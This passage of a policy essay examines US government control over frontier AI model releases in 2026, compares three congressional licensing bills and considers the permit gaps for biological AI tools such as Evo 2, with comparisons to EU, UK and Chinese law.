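OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without a legal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies after two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. Press reports describe more government control. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback.

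In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump had told agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The framework didn't exist yet, so OpenAI and the government improvised.

OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. The preview was short, and Sol was evidently on general sale by mid-July, since Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, says competition from it forced Anthropic to keep Fable in its subscription plans.

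The preview was only partly voluntary, since OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after Anthropic had been forced to withdraw its best models. When a member of Congress asked Kessler what would make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, has argued that the country has had an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. Other critics pointed out that companies had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal.

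### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would replace this improvisation with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Condition for release | Support |
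|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval in advance | Democratic |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan), revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Democratic |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy), discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release | Two Democrats and one Republican |

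The MONITOR Act comes closest to a permit in the ordinary sense. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. The text of that version, in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists include helping someone develop or release a biological weapon. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led that version, has not formally joined the revised one.

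The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models trail closed ones by perhaps three to eight months, so anything a closed model can do today would probably be freely available before those measures applied.

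Anthropic says it supports a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. But a draft bill that it circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, makes that support look weaker. Hashim writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

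### Approving a model is not approving its users

All three bills regulate developers and their models. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none would require a scientist to hold a licence, and none would decide which laboratories may use a restricted model. By contrast, the vetting schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic decide only who may use a model that the company has already chosen to offer.

A regulator would find it hard to decide whether to permit a model without also deciding who may use it. Because Fable and Mythos share a model, a regulator that judged only the model would have to approve or reject both. Rejecting both would ban a product that most people use safely, and approving both would let anyone use the version with looser safeguards. To treat them differently, the regulator would have to judge the classifiers and the vetting as well. A permit for Mythos might then limit its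 use to verified institutions, and the government would in practice be setting the rules for tiered access.

Approval at release could also go out of date quickly. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 refused fewer restricted biology prompts in July than in May. If a permit had depended on the May result, the regulator would have had to forbid the change or retest the model.

The Select Agent Program, which already licenses users in biology, has published criteria and a right of appeal. The list of trusted partners for Mythos 5, the nearest equivalent for an AI model, had neither.

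### Law on biological AI tools

The bills are written for frontier models, which are usually large general ones, and most biological AI tools are far smaller. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act at 10^26 computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters times the amount of data. For the largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and read 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, this gives:

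6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

That is about one forty-fifth of the threshold. AlphaFold 3's open rivals would probably fall below it too.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a stricter reporting threshold for biological models. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 22. The order did not require permits, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

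European Union law also has a gap here. The AI Act's strictest duties for developers of general-purpose models apply only to those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that writes only DNA doesn't fit that description. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

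In the United Kingdom, AISI tests leading models by agreement with their developers and has no power to license them. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt research institutions that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. None of these rules requires anyone to hold a licence before using a biological AI tool. The most detailed proposal for binding controls on such tools is still Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict the data and, at the highest levels, the models trained on them.

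### What a permit would add

A permit requirement would apply to every host in the country, so a company with strict vetting would not lose customers to a domestic rival with lax vetting. It could also save researchers some work, because a laboratory that wants GPT-Rosalind, Mythos and a restricted protein model now has to apply separately for each, and a single government approval could cover all three.

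A government can also check applicants against government records that a company can't search, as the FBI does for people seeking access to select agents. OpenAI relies mostly on documents from the applicant and the employer. These records would help catch impostors, but an insider with a clean history would still pass.

Penalties would be stronger too. A host can close the account of someone who lied on an application, but a prosecutor could charge them with a crime. The threat of prosecution would probably deter a domestic reseller who rents out approved accounts, but it would do much less to deter one overseas.

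Whether a rejected laboratory can appeal depends on how the law is written. A statute could entitle it to reasons and an independent hearing, whereas OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion. The June restriction, though imposed by a government, gave customers neither. Kessler told Congress that "is-informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications receive, which includes the State, Defense and Energy departments. An agency could therefore impose a licence requirement with less scrutiny than a licence application would receive.

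### What a permit would risk

Delay is the most predictable drawback of requiring permits. Suppose open-weight models trail a new closed model by 93 days, as in Raschka's December estimate, and the government takes 30 days to review the closed model before anyone can use it. If open models keep arriving on the same schedule, defenders have 63 days to prepare instead of 93. Early access for trusted partners would avoid much of this loss if the partners are well chosen. Operators of critical infrastructure were sensible partners for a cybersecurity model. For a biological model, the list should include vaccine developers and public health laboratories, and some of the most useful ones will be abroad.

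That would be difficult under export law, which sorts people by nationality. Access under the vetting schemes depends on where a scientist works and what the work is for, but the June order would have treated a Canadian researcher at an American vaccine laboratory the same as a foreign intelligence officer until the researcher received a licence. Nationality is also a poor guide to the insider threat. The man the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters was an American who worked for the US Army. Export controls make more sense against foreign weapons programmes, but a worldwide rule burdens many other countries in order to target a few.

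Large firms may also do better than small ones. A list of about 20 companies leaves out nearly every university and start-up, and big companies can more easily afford the lawyers and staff needed to get onto the next one. Officials who pick customers one by one could reward companies they like. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test.

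These objections are strong against the arrangements of June 2026, but weaker against a statute with deadlines, public standards and a right of appeal to a court. Even a good statute would cause delays, though. Some organisations have waited years to register with the Select Agent Program, which suggests that the delays can be serious.

### Weights that are already public

Neither a permit nor a voluntary scheme can recall weights that people have downloaded. US export rules generally don't apply to published software and technology. Congress could change that rule, but the change wouldn't retrieve existing copies.

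A permit could do more before a model is released. If an American developer planned to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, a regulator with the power to block releases could stop it. Today the developer decides. Blocking publication may be the best use of this power, because publishing weights is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The permit requirement would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, which could publish a similar model a few months later.

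Congress could instead make it illegal to run certain published models without a licence, much as it made unregistered possession of select agents illegal after 2001. Inspectors can check the vials at every registered organisation against its inventory, but they could not account for every copy of a model as widely downloaded as Evo, because anyone with a copy can make another in minutes. Universities and companies would probably delete their copies or apply for licences, but someone planning to misuse a model would have little reason to do either.
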